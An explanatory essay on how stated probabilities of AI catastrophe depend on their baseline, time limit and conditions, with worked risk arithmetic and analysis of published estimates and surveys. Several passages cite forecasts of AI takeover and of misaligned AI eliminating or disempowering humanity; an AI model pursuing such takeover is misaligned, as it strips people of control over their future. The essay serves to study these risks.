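# Specifying the counterfactual baseline when stating probabilities of AI catastrophe

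## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe leaves open

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some of these outcomes leave people alive, such as a war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, or a worldwide dictatorship that technology makes permanent (Greaves, 2023, *Concepts of existential catastrophe*). Many researchers think that advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all intellectual work, could cause such a catastrophe, and some put a percentage on it. This percentage is informally called "p(doom)", where p stands for probability. The term began as shorthand on internet forums and reached the newspapers in 2023. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has put his figure below 0.01%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,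 puts his above 95%.

A stated probability of AI catastrophe is a subjective probability, or degree of belief. Nobody can calculate it by counting past cases, because there is no record of earlier worlds that built advanced AI. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) describes the relevant kind of probability as roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer should have given the evidence now available. He gives the example of a cave that may contain a hungry lion. Even if the cave is empty, it is unsafe for a person who cannot tell, in the sense that matters when deciding whether to go in.

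People with different evidence will state different percentages, but they may also be answering different questions. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (Isaac King, 2024) lists several meanings of "p(doom)", with different time limits and conditions. A reader of the post pointed out that the list left out catastrophes from causes other than AI. King agreed that this was another source of confusion, because one person might report a high figure out of fear of bioterrorism and another might take it as a statement about AI.

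A commenter on the post also gave a hypothetical example in which humans bring about doom with or without AI in 50% of cases, AI directly causes an avoidable doom in 5%, and AI prevents one in 15%. The commenter asked what single number that comes to, but the answer depends on the question. It is 5% if the question is how likely AI is to directly cause an avoidable doom, more than 50% if the question is how much danger the world is in, and a reduction of about ten percentage points if the question is how much AI changes the risk.

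### Five kinds of risk

A baseline is the alternative course of events with which someone compares a risk. The toy numbers gave several answers because each question had a different baseline, or none. Three quantities are enough to write the possible answers down:

- *a* is the probability that advanced AI, once somebody builds it, causes an existential catastrophe.
- *b* is the probability of an existential catastrophe over a stated period if nobody builds advanced AI.
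- *r* is the probability that something else causes an existential catastrophe over the same period, given that advanced AI arrives and does not cause one itself.

If advanced AI arrives at the start of the period, the five kinds of risk are then:

- Absolute risk = *a*. It is the chance that AI causes the catastrophe, compared with nothing.
- Background risk = *b*.
- Relative risk = *a* / *b*. It sets the AI risk beside the background risk.
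- Total risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe from any cause, on a stated assumption about AI. Without advanced AI it is simply *b*. With advanced AI it is *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*, since the other causes can only strike worlds that the AI has spared.
- Net risk = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r* − *b*, the total with advanced AI minus the total without it. A negative figure means that AI lowers the danger.

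*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) defines total risk as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe over time, so a total without a stated period means very little. The total also treats existential catastrophes caused by a plague, a war or a hostile AI as equally bad. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Total existential risk* defends this by arguing that all such outcomes fall so far short of a good future that the differences among them hardly matter. It makes an exception for hellish outcomes, which create vast suffering as well as destroying the chance of a good future.

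### A worked example

Suppose that advanced AI arrives now and carries a 10% transition risk, which is a risk the world runs only once, as it moves from one state to another. Without AI, the chance of a catastrophe from other causes over the coming century is 8%. If the transition goes well, AI helps people cut that 8% to 1%. These numbers are invented, but McAleese defends the idea of a large drop, arguing that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans) with the right goals could remove most other risks.

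The absolute risk is 10% and the relative risk is 10/8, or 1.25. In 1,000 hypothetical worlds, AI ends 100, and other causes end 1% of the remaining 900, or nine more. The total risk with AI is therefore 109 in 1,000, or 10.9%. Without AI it would be 80 in 1,000, or 8%, so the net risk is +2.9 percentage points. On these numbers, AI makes the century more dangerous, but by much less than "10%" suggests.

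Suppose instead that the other risks are 20% without AI and that a successful transition cuts them to 2.5%, the same eightfold reduction as before. The absolute risk from AI is still 10%, but the relative risk is now 0.5, the total risk with AI is 12.25%, and the net risk is about −7.8 percentage points. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree on whether building it makes the world safer, because they disagree about engineered pandemics.

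If the background risk is again 8% and AI does not reduce it, the total risk with AI is 10% plus 8% of the remaining 90%, or 17.2%, and the net risk is +9.2 points.

| | Background 8%, AI cuts it to 1% | Background 20%, AI cuts it to 2.5% | Background 8%, AI leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Relative risk | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Total risk without AI | 8% | 20% | 8% |
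| Total risk with AI | 10.9% | 12.25% | 17.2% |
| Net risk, in points | +2.9 | −7.75 | +9.2 |

The relative risk is the same in the left and right columns although the net risk is three times as large on the right. A ratio of AI risk to background risk contains no information about what AI does to the background. (An epidemiologist would probably expect "relative risk" to mean something else, the total with AI divided by the total without it. In the left column that is 1.36.)

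### Why causes do not simply add

The net risk in the right-hand column is +9.2 and not +10, even though AI adds a 10% danger and reduces no other danger, because some of the worlds lost to AI would have perished anyway. Out of 1,000 worlds, 80 would have perished from some other cause without AI. If the causes are independent, an AI catastrophe strikes about eight of those 80 first. Those eight are not additional losses, which lowers the net risk by 0.8 points.

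Medical statisticians routinely face this problem, which they call competing risks. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) define a competing event in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* as one that makes the event of interest impossible. For example, a patient who dies of heart disease cannot later die of prostate cancer. Bostrom notes that existential catastrophes can pre-empt one another in the same way.

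Ignoring competing risks can produce probabilities that add up to more than 100%. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* (Kim, 2024) estimates the probabilities of death from the treatment and of relapse within three years for 81 patients who had a stem cell transplant after intensive preparatory treatment. Estimating each risk as if the other did not compete with it gave 58% for treatment deaths and 50% for relapse, a total of 108%, even though some patients were alive and free of disease. Counting only whichever event came first gave 50% and 30%, a total of 80%. The relapse figure fell more because many of the treatment deaths came early, before those patients could relapse.

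"The risk from cause X" can mean two things. Young and colleagues distinguish the risk with competing events eliminated, which is how often X would happen if nothing else could happen first, from the risk without eliminating them, which is how often X will actually happen. In the worked example the two are equal for AI, because AI arrives immediately and no other catastrophe can come before it. If AI arrived only after fifty years, with the 8% background risk spread evenly over the century, about 4% of worlds would already have been lost. The transition would still carry a 10% chance of catastrophe for any world that reached it, but the overall chance that AI causes the catastrophe would be 9.6%. Statisticians often call the risk with competing events eliminated "net risk", which is unrelated to the net risk defined above as the difference between two totals.

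The changes in risk from each cause add up to the net change if every risk is a risk without elimination in both worlds. In the left-hand column of the table, the risk of AI catastrophe rises from 0% to 10%, while the risk of other catastrophes falls from 8% to 0.9%, which is 1% of the 90% of cases with no AI catastrophe. These changes of +10 and −7.1 percentage points sum to the net risk of +2.9. Young and colleagues show that when each of two events rules out the other, the effect on the risk of either event is the sum of the two separate effects.

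A separate effect can be badly misleading on its own. In the right-hand column, other catastrophes fall from 8% to 7.2% only because an AI catastrophe sometimes happens first. In the same way, a drug that killed patients through heart disease would reduce the number who die of prostate cancer. Somebody who looked only at that line could wrongly conclude that AI had prevented some wars and pandemics.

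The overlap matters little when the risks are 10% or less. Adding 10% and 8%, for example, gives 18%, while the true figure is 17.2%. It matters a lot when the estimates are very high. If someone thinks that AI has a 90% chance of ending the world, 7.2 of the 8 percentage points of background risk fall on worlds that AI would have ended anyway. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths give a more extreme case, in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. The chance of surviving both is the product of the two, so raising the 4% to 9% increases it to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% increases it to only 3.2%. When they asked people to divide a budget among several such risks, the participants spread the money too evenly.

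Stating an AI estimate "conditional on no other catastrophe happening first" does not remove the influence of other causes. *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes*, a forum post from 2018, illustrates this with an imaginary forecaster named Alice. Leaving war aside, Alice thinks that human-level AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years, so her median date is 50 years away. Leaving AI aside, she thinks that a nuclear war is certain within the same period and equally likely at any time. If she conditions on AI coming before the war, she mostly excludes scenarios with late AI, because war usually comes first in them, and early AI becomes more likely. The post gives her new median as 33 years. That is actually the mean, and the median is about 29, but both are well below the original 50. The condition can also distort a probability of catastrophe. If AI becomes safer as researchers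 get more time to work on it, as McAleese expects, then a condition that favours early AI also favours dangerous AI.

Unlike Alice's two dates, real causes are probably not independent. One commenter on the post objected that military conflict both raises the danger of nuclear war and drives the development of AI. Data would not easily settle whether the causes are independent. Kim points out that the independence of competing risks is untestable even in a hospital, because when a patient dies of one cause, no one can observe when the other would have killed them. The formula for total risk with AI still holds without independence, provided that *r* is the risk in worlds where the transition went well and not a general estimate of other risks. Those worlds may be unusually careful or lucky in other respects too.

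### Intervening and observing

Background risk is the probability of catastrophe "if nobody builds advanced AI", a condition that can be read as an observation or as an intervention. Read as an observation, it means learning that a world never built advanced AI and asking how that world probably fared. A baseline needs the intervention, which means taking the world as it is, stopping it from building advanced AI, and asking what follows.

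The probability of catastrophe among worlds that never build advanced AI can differ greatly from the probability if AI were prevented. Suppose 1,000 worlds face the 8% background risk, and AI is due at mid-century. Forty worlds perish before then. Of the 960 that reach mid-century, 912 build AI and 48 agree not to, and two of those 48 later perish from some other cause. So 88 worlds never build advanced AI, and 42 of them perish, which is about 48%. Forty of those 42 lack AI because they perished before it was due. If someone had stopped all 1,000 worlds from building AI, about 80 would have perished. A person who used the 48% as the background risk would wrongly conclude that AI greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe.

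The error can also run in the other direction. A world that refrains from building AI may have governments that cooperate well, and such governments are presumably better at avoiding nuclear war. An estimate based on that world's record would then understate the background risk.

The blogger dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, discusses a real case of the same ambiguity. In 2022 a forecasting market's prices implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it did not. These prices are consistent with two explanations. The declaration might itself more than triple the danger, which dynomight thinks is probably the right reading, or it might do no harm in itself and merely reveal that NATO's leaders are aggressive and likely to take other dangerous steps. The reliable way to remove the ambiguity is to make the decision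 at random, so that it reveals nothing about the people who make it, but this can't be done for a decision about whether humanity builds advanced AI.

Philosophers have a more exact version of the distinction. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that AI has made permanent, though only the inner circle knows it is permanent and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. Then the public finds out. Conditioning on the discovery, the ordinary way of updating on news, makes the future look terrible, even though the discovery did no damage. Greaves prefers to use counterfactual imaging here. This method takes each possible world in which the event does not happen and moves its probability to the worlds that would have come about if the event had happened, without changing the past to explain the event. Under this method, the discovery does not change the probability of a permanent dictatorship.

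Imaging on "nobody builds advanced AI" leaves the forty early collapses among the 1,000 worlds unchanged and lets the 912 worlds that would have built AI continue without it. This gives the 8% figure. But imaging requires some account of how those 912 worlds would have continued, and the phrase "no advanced AI" is too vague to provide one.

### What a baseline must fix

At least four things need settling before "without advanced AI" describes a definite course of events.

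1. Whether AI is absent for ever or only late. In the worked example, building AI now adds 2.9 points of danger compared with a century without it. Suppose instead that the alternative is to build it at the end of the century, at the same 10% risk. Then 8% of worlds perish while waiting and a tenth of the rest perish at the transition, a total of 17.2%, and building now looks better by 6.3 points. If the wait allows researchers to bring the transition risk down to 2%, the delayed path totals 9.8% and building now is worse again, by about one point. "For ever" has a difficulty of its own. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the most that technology could achieve, as an existential catastrophe. If nobody can get that far without advanced AI, then on his definition a permanent absence of AI is itself a catastrophe and the background risk is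 100%. Anyone who wants a more useful number has to choose a delay as the baseline, or else say that the missing AI does not count.

2. Whether today's models remain. A world that stops at the AI systems of 2026 still has those systems, along with whatever they contribute to cyberattacks, biological research or the defence against either. A world with no such systems at all is a different baseline, and hardly anybody could bring it about now.

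3. Whether other technologies advance. McAleese expects a delay of AI to raise the danger from synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, which assumes that those fields keep moving. If stopping AI also slows them down, because AI would have done much of the research, part of that danger recedes as well. Freezing them at their present level gives a lower background risk again, but few people who propose to delay AI propose that too.

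4. What keeps AI from arriving. A treaty, a collapse of the chip industry and a world government with the power to search every data centre would all do it, and each would change the other risks in its own way. One of Bostrom's routes to permanent stagnation is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A baseline that relies on such a regime has to include the chance that the regime is itself the catastrophe.

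A baseline could settle all four by assuming that, until 2100, an international treaty keeps every developer from going beyond the models in use at the end of 2026, those models stay available, and biotechnology keeps advancing at about its present pace.

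## Reading a published estimate: event, time limit and conditions

Few published estimates fix as much as that treaty baseline does. A reader usually has to work out from the wording what an estimate covers, and can do most of the work with four questions:

1. Which event? Extinction, the death of most people, AI systems taking control and a permanently worse future are different outcomes with different probabilities.
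2. By when? The limit may be a calendar date or a number of years after advanced AI arrives. Often there is none.
3. From which causes? The figure may cover only AI systems that act against people, or also people who misuse AI, wars fought over AI, or anything at all.
4. On what conditions? The forecaster may assume that somebody builds advanced AI, that nobody pauses its development, or that developers keep up their present safety work.

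Isaac King's list of meanings for "p(doom)" includes the chance that AI kills everyone within about a decade, the chance that it does so over a century or more, and the chance that people die soon after somebody builds human-level AI or superintelligence. A ten-year figure depends heavily on how fast AI improves, while a figure that assumes superintelligence depends mainly on whether anyone can control it. Estimates in words need a stated event and date as much as percentages do. This includes broad buckets such as "somewhat likely" and "rather unlikely", which one commenter on King's post thought were the best anyone can do because so much rests on assumptions.

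Some of the best-known estimates leave almost all of the four questions unanswered. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts the probability of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. It also quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 gave a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Neither quotation contains a date. Amodei's words could describe either a war that killed a tenth of humanity or extinction. Even so, such estimates often appear together in a single column. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven people's estimates, from below 0.01% to 99.9%, although it warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment.

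### Scott Alexander's 20% and 44%

Scott Alexander published a series of linked probabilities in *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given companies' current safety work, he estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs to cross this point will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not eliminate humanity, he estimates an additional 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. The AIs might be partly misaligned (their goals differ from what people intended), they might serve a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war or engineered pandemic might occur on the way to superintelligence.

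The 30% applies to the 80% of cases in which humanity is not eliminated, so it adds 24 percentage points:

20% + (80% × 30%) = 44%

Yet Alexander states his p(doom) as 20% and does not explain the gap. Perhaps "doom" for him means only the elimination of humanity, in which case 44% is closer to his probability of an existential catastrophe. But he also thinks that things would probably go fine in most cases where a dictator seized power with the help of AI, because a secure ruler in a world of plenty would have little reason to be brutal. Some of the outcomes in the 24-point gap may therefore be milder than "permanently curtailed" suggests. His 40% chance that the world in 2100 looks like utopia to its inhabitants doesn't settle the question, because it is compatible with either a 20% or a 44% chance of catastrophe. Somebody who cites him should give 20% for elimination and 44% for elimination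 or permanent curtailment.

The chain has no time limit. Alexander's median date for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034. He gives even odds that the point of no return follows within ten years, and a 25% chance that it takes more than fifty years. Some of the 44% could therefore come from outcomes in the next century. Combining his dates with his risks would not give a consistent figure for this century, because he assumes in a footnote to the dates that there is no nuclear war or international pause, while the 30% step includes nuclear war.

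The assumed level of safety work makes a large difference too. If companies did only as much as ordinary commercial incentives encourage, Alexander would raise the probability of the first step from 20% to 50%. With the second step unchanged, the total would be 65%.

Alexander also gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI crosses the point of no return. He does not lower his 20% estimate to 12%, the figure he would get by treating the 40% of worlds with a pause as safe. He argues that pauses are likelier in worlds that were going to do better anyway, because slow progress and early warnings make both a pause and successful safety work more likely. He also thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger, perhaps for centuries, and "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". His estimate is a few points above 20% assuming no pause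 and a few points below when he allows for the possibility of one, and he rounds both to 20%. He admits that he may be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

Alexander's lower figure is an average over worlds that pause and worlds that do not. Suppose it is 18%, and the figure without a pause is 23%. If 40% of worlds pause, the risk in those worlds must be about 10.5%, since 0.6 × 23% + 0.4 × 10.5% = 18%. This is another case where observing a condition differs from bringing it about, because on his account the worlds that pause are safer to begin with. The pause itself therefore does not account for the whole difference between 23% and 10.5%.

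His remark about delay is true only of a figure without a time limit. If a pause moved a 20% transition risk from 2040 to 2110 and changed nothing else, the chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe would still be 20%, but the chance of one by 2100 would fall from 20% to zero. The seventy extra years make no difference to the open-ended figure, while they lower the 2100 figure as if the catastrophe had been prevented rather than postponed. Neither figure includes the other dangers people would face during the pause, which Alexander estimates separately.

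### Paul Christiano's estimates, 2023 and 2026

Paul Christiano helped to invent the standard method of training AI systems on human feedback and founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation. In 2023 he answered several versions of the question separately:

- He gave 22% to an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values or care much about helping people govern the world. Of this, 15 points came from AI that humans build and 7 from smarter AI that those systems build later.
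- He gave 20% to the death of most humans within ten years of the building of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 points, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, for 9.
- He gave 46% to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within the same ten years. This consisted of the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths without a takeover, and 15 for other failures such as a permanent dystopia.

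Depending on the question, Christiano's "p(doom)" was 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists only the 46%, next to Bengio's 20%. More than half of the 46% involves no takeover. Christiano said that if AI sped up the world and some other technology then killed everyone, he would not call that death "from AI". He still counted it, because it would come soon and he doubted that the distinction would comfort many people. The 46% therefore probably includes some background risk from wars that would have broken out in those ten years anyway, and readers cannot separate out that risk using his published figures.

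These all-things-considered estimates took into account people's efforts to prevent a disaster. He would have raised the 15% for human-built AI to about 50% if nobody tried to avoid a takeover, and he thought eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely if that lack of effort continued indefinitely. But he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent alternative, partly because it is hard to separate government policy from what companies do voluntarily. He also asked readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", since he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

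In a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano, by then on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions, with a person who tried to stop them being as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. He found it hard to quantify "high", but put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will reduce the risk by slowing development.

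Christiano's 2026 coin flip is about takeover, so the 2023 figure to compare it with is 22%. Comparing it with the 46% would suggest that he had hardly changed his mind. The time limit and the conditions also differ. In 2023 he allowed for realistic prevention and counted time from when somebody built powerful AI. In 2026 that period had already begun, and the coin flip assumes the fastest possible development. He has clearly become more alarmed, but the two published numbers do not measure by how much.

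A few days later, Christiano gave a one-year figure on a podcast, stressing that he spoke as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more if developers race ahead without precautions. A 10% risk in each of three years would come to about 27%, well short of a coin flip. The two statements are still compatible, because the coin flip assumes faster development and Christiano expects much of the three-year risk to come after the first year.

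News coverage of the lecture added two more kinds of claim. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports the lecturer's remark that an AI accident was the likeliest cause of death for most people in the room. This ranks AI against heart disease, cancer and everything else that might kill a particular person, and a cause can rank first with a probability far below 50%. Wells's subheading, "AI will probably kill most of us", is a stronger claim than any of the passages Wells quotes. In those passages, Christiano called a takeover at most about as likely as not, and said it was reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after one.

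### How survey wording moves the answer

An individual forecaster's opinion is hard to separate from the effect of the question's wording. The research group AI Impacts can measure that effect in its surveys of AI researchers because it assigns different wordings at random. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. Most of them received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

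Nearly all respondents were also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that such machines will exist at some point, they had to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Cause, time limit and assumption | Median | Mean | Researchers who gave at least 10% |
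|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", no time limit | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no time limit | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways future AI advances could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more probable than all of those ways together. The researchers nevertheless gave it a higher median, 10% compared with 5%. The smaller 2022 survey had the same two medians. This is probably because naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to imagine. If so, an estimate for a narrow cause can be higher than an estimate for a broad one merely because the question mentioned the narrow cause.

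The 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. The researchers may have expected most of the danger to fall within the century. On one wording, they collectively gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. But when asked instead about the automation of every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, so some may have paid little attention to the limit.

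The mean probability of disaster was lowest when respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, even though that assumption should raise the probability if it changes it at all. The question's format may be the reason, since having to divide 100% among five outcomes reminds respondents to leave room for the good ones.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on the survey emphasises that the medians are similar, all either 5% or 10%. Researchers who had thought little about the subject also had a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the typical respondent saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction, but much weaker evidence about what they had in mind. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, and some respondents wrote in other outcomes. The questions also did not specify how much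 safety work or regulation to assume. They did not ask what would happen to humanity without advanced AI, so the answers are absolute risks in the terms used here.

The answer format can affect an estimate even more than the question does. AI Impacts discusses a related study in which people first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people given the usual prompt. AI Impacts cautions that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

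AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 and in October 2025 described the results as "coming soon". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, still used the 2023 answers for comparison. Kauk put the "future AI advances" question word for word to 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median was 10%, against the researchers' 5%. The middle 90% of the models' answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, and the researchers' between 0% and 70%. The models' answers are not independent of one another. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, including published polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

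Organisers of a Harvard event asked nearly the same question but added a parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. The new condition may have raised the figure, but its effect cannot be separated from those of other differences. The audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, answered in bands instead of exact numbers, and had seen two more years of AI progress.

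### An estimate that answers all four questions

A survey can settle most of these ambiguities in advance. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It asked for separate probabilities by 2030, 2050 and 2100, for catastrophes directly caused by AI and for those from any cause, and under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

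With slow progress, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%, and the median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. The institute says rapid progress raises the probability of an AI catastrophe roughly fivefold, which fits the 2050 and 2100 figures, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold.

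The 10% by 2100 is not a probability of existential catastrophe, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, or could permanently lose control of its future without any mass death. The panel also disagreed about causes. Some experts thought AI was so involved in every path to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others considered the non-AI dangers substantial in their own right. The gap between the fast and slow scenarios is only a rough guide to the danger that faster progress adds, because the two worlds may differ in more than their AI.

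The table applies the four questions to the main estimates. A dash means that the wording gives no answer.

| Estimate | Which event? | By when? | From which causes? | On what conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 10–25% | Vague: civilisation-scale failure | – | AI, from the context | – |
| Bengio, 20% | Vague: "catastrophic" | – | AI, from the context | – |
| Alexander's stated p(doom), 20% | Unclear: perhaps elimination only | – | AI | Same rounded figure with no pause or a possible one |
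| Alexander's chain, 44% | Elimination or permanent curtailment of humanity | – | AI, plus war or pandemic on the way to superintelligence | AI crosses the point of no return; current safety work |
| Christiano 2023, 22% | AI takeover | Mostly within ten years of powerful AI | AI systems | Realistic prevention |
| Christiano 2023, 46% | Irreversibly worse future | Ten years after powerful AI | AI and other dangers of rapid change | Realistic prevention |
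| Christiano 2026, about 50% | AI takeover | Three years | AI systems | Fastest possible development |
| Christiano 2026, about 10% | AI takeover | One year | AI systems | Partly: higher if developers race |
| AI Impacts, "future AI advances", median 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years in one version, otherwise – | Any AI advance | – |
| AI Impacts, loss of control, median 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | – | Failure to control AI | – |
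| AI Impacts, "extremely bad", median 5% | Vague: extinction is only an example | "In the long run" | High-level machine intelligence | Such machines exist |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median 10% | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | AI directly, with a separate figure for any cause | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |

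## Choosing between an absolute, a relative and a net figure

Most of the published estimates above are absolute risks, which are useful for some purposes and misleading for others. Someone checking whether a technology meets a safety standard needs a different figure from someone deciding whether to build it.

### Absolute risk and safety limits

A forecaster can state an absolute risk without describing how the century would go if nobody built advanced AI. This is an advantage because, if somebody does build it, no one can observe what would have happened without it.

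Safety regulators also use absolute figures for industrial hazards. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives guideline limits on the chance that an activity kills a particular person in a given year. It normally treats a risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers as unacceptable whatever the benefits. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone over the next ten years, each person's risk would be about 1% a year, or 100 times the limit for the public. This comparison does not depend on how dangerous the world would be without AI.

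Some people object to AI development mainly because a few companies impose the danger on everyone else. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, reports that they ask who gave OpenAI and Google the right to release these systems on an unsuspecting world. On this view, a company can't excuse the danger by promising to cure diseases or prevent wars, because the people at risk never agreed to the exchange. Aaronson replies that one could ask the same about the printing press, electric power and cars. He also asks what right anyone has to take generative AI away now that people have seen what it can do.

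He uses a historical example to argue against judging a technology by its own dangers alone. In the 1970s and 1980s, activists fought nuclear power because they feared meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. In his view, they made reactors so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel instead, which helped cause today's climate crisis. A commenter replied that many activists must have expected fossil fuels to run out soon anyway, which would mean that they did have a baseline in mind, but a mistaken one.

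The British limits mostly avoid this problem because closing one chemical plant hardly changes the other dangers people face. The net risk is then almost the same as the absolute risk, as in the right-hand column of the worked example. For advanced AI, the two can differ widely if it greatly changes the danger from pandemics or war. The Health and Safety Executive justifies the 1-in-a-million level partly by comparing it with a person's average chance of dying from any cause, which is far higher, at about 1 in 100 a year.

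Even an absolute figure can require some idea of the world without AI. In a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson expects AI to play some part in any future catastrophe, because it will play some part in everything. He imagines the survivors around a fire, still arguing about how much AI had to do with it. Saying that AI caused a nuclear war roughly means that the war would not have happened without AI. Absolute figures are therefore clearest for events such as an AI takeover, where the cause is not in doubt.

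### Relative risk and rankings

People who allocate money or political attention have to compare dangers. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called in a one-sentence statement for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several leading AI companies signed it. The statement contained no percentages, and a rough ranking doesn't need them. A ratio also removes some errors, because a pessimist who doubles every estimate leaves the ratio of AI risk to background risk unchanged.

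But a ratio doesn't show how large either risk is. An AI risk ten times the background risk could mean 10% against 1%, or 0.001% against 0.0001%. A ratio caused alarm in 1995, when British authorities warned that a new type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, 2007) explains that the risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and the paper cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

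The choice of period can also greatly change the ratio. In the worked example, a 10% transition risk set beside an 8% background risk over a century gives a ratio of 1.25. If the transition takes place in the coming decade and the background risk is the same in every decade, the ten-year comparison is 10% against about 0.8%, a ratio of 12.5, even though the underlying risks are the same. A relative risk should therefore always come with both percentages and the period they cover.

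Ranking dangers by size is also not enough to decide how to spend money, because it may be better to spend more on a smaller danger if the money would reduce it by more than it would reduce a larger one.

### Net risk and decisions

The argument for a net figure is that only the differences between options matter when choosing between them. If an asteroid is equally likely to destroy civilisation whether or not anyone builds AI, that risk is no reason to prefer either course. Nick Bostrom makes a similar point by comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. If all existential catastrophes are equally bad and all futures without one are equally good, the better option is the one with the lower total risk.

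US agencies already have to reason this way about regulations. Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, normally requires a "no action" baseline, a forecast of the world if the agency does not adopt the proposed rule. The agency must consider how markets, other regulations and compliance with them will change, rather than assume that the present continues. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice among them matters, it should consider reporting results for more than one. It should also look for "countervailing risks", such as the danger to drivers if a fuel-economy rule leads manufacturers to build lighter vehicles.

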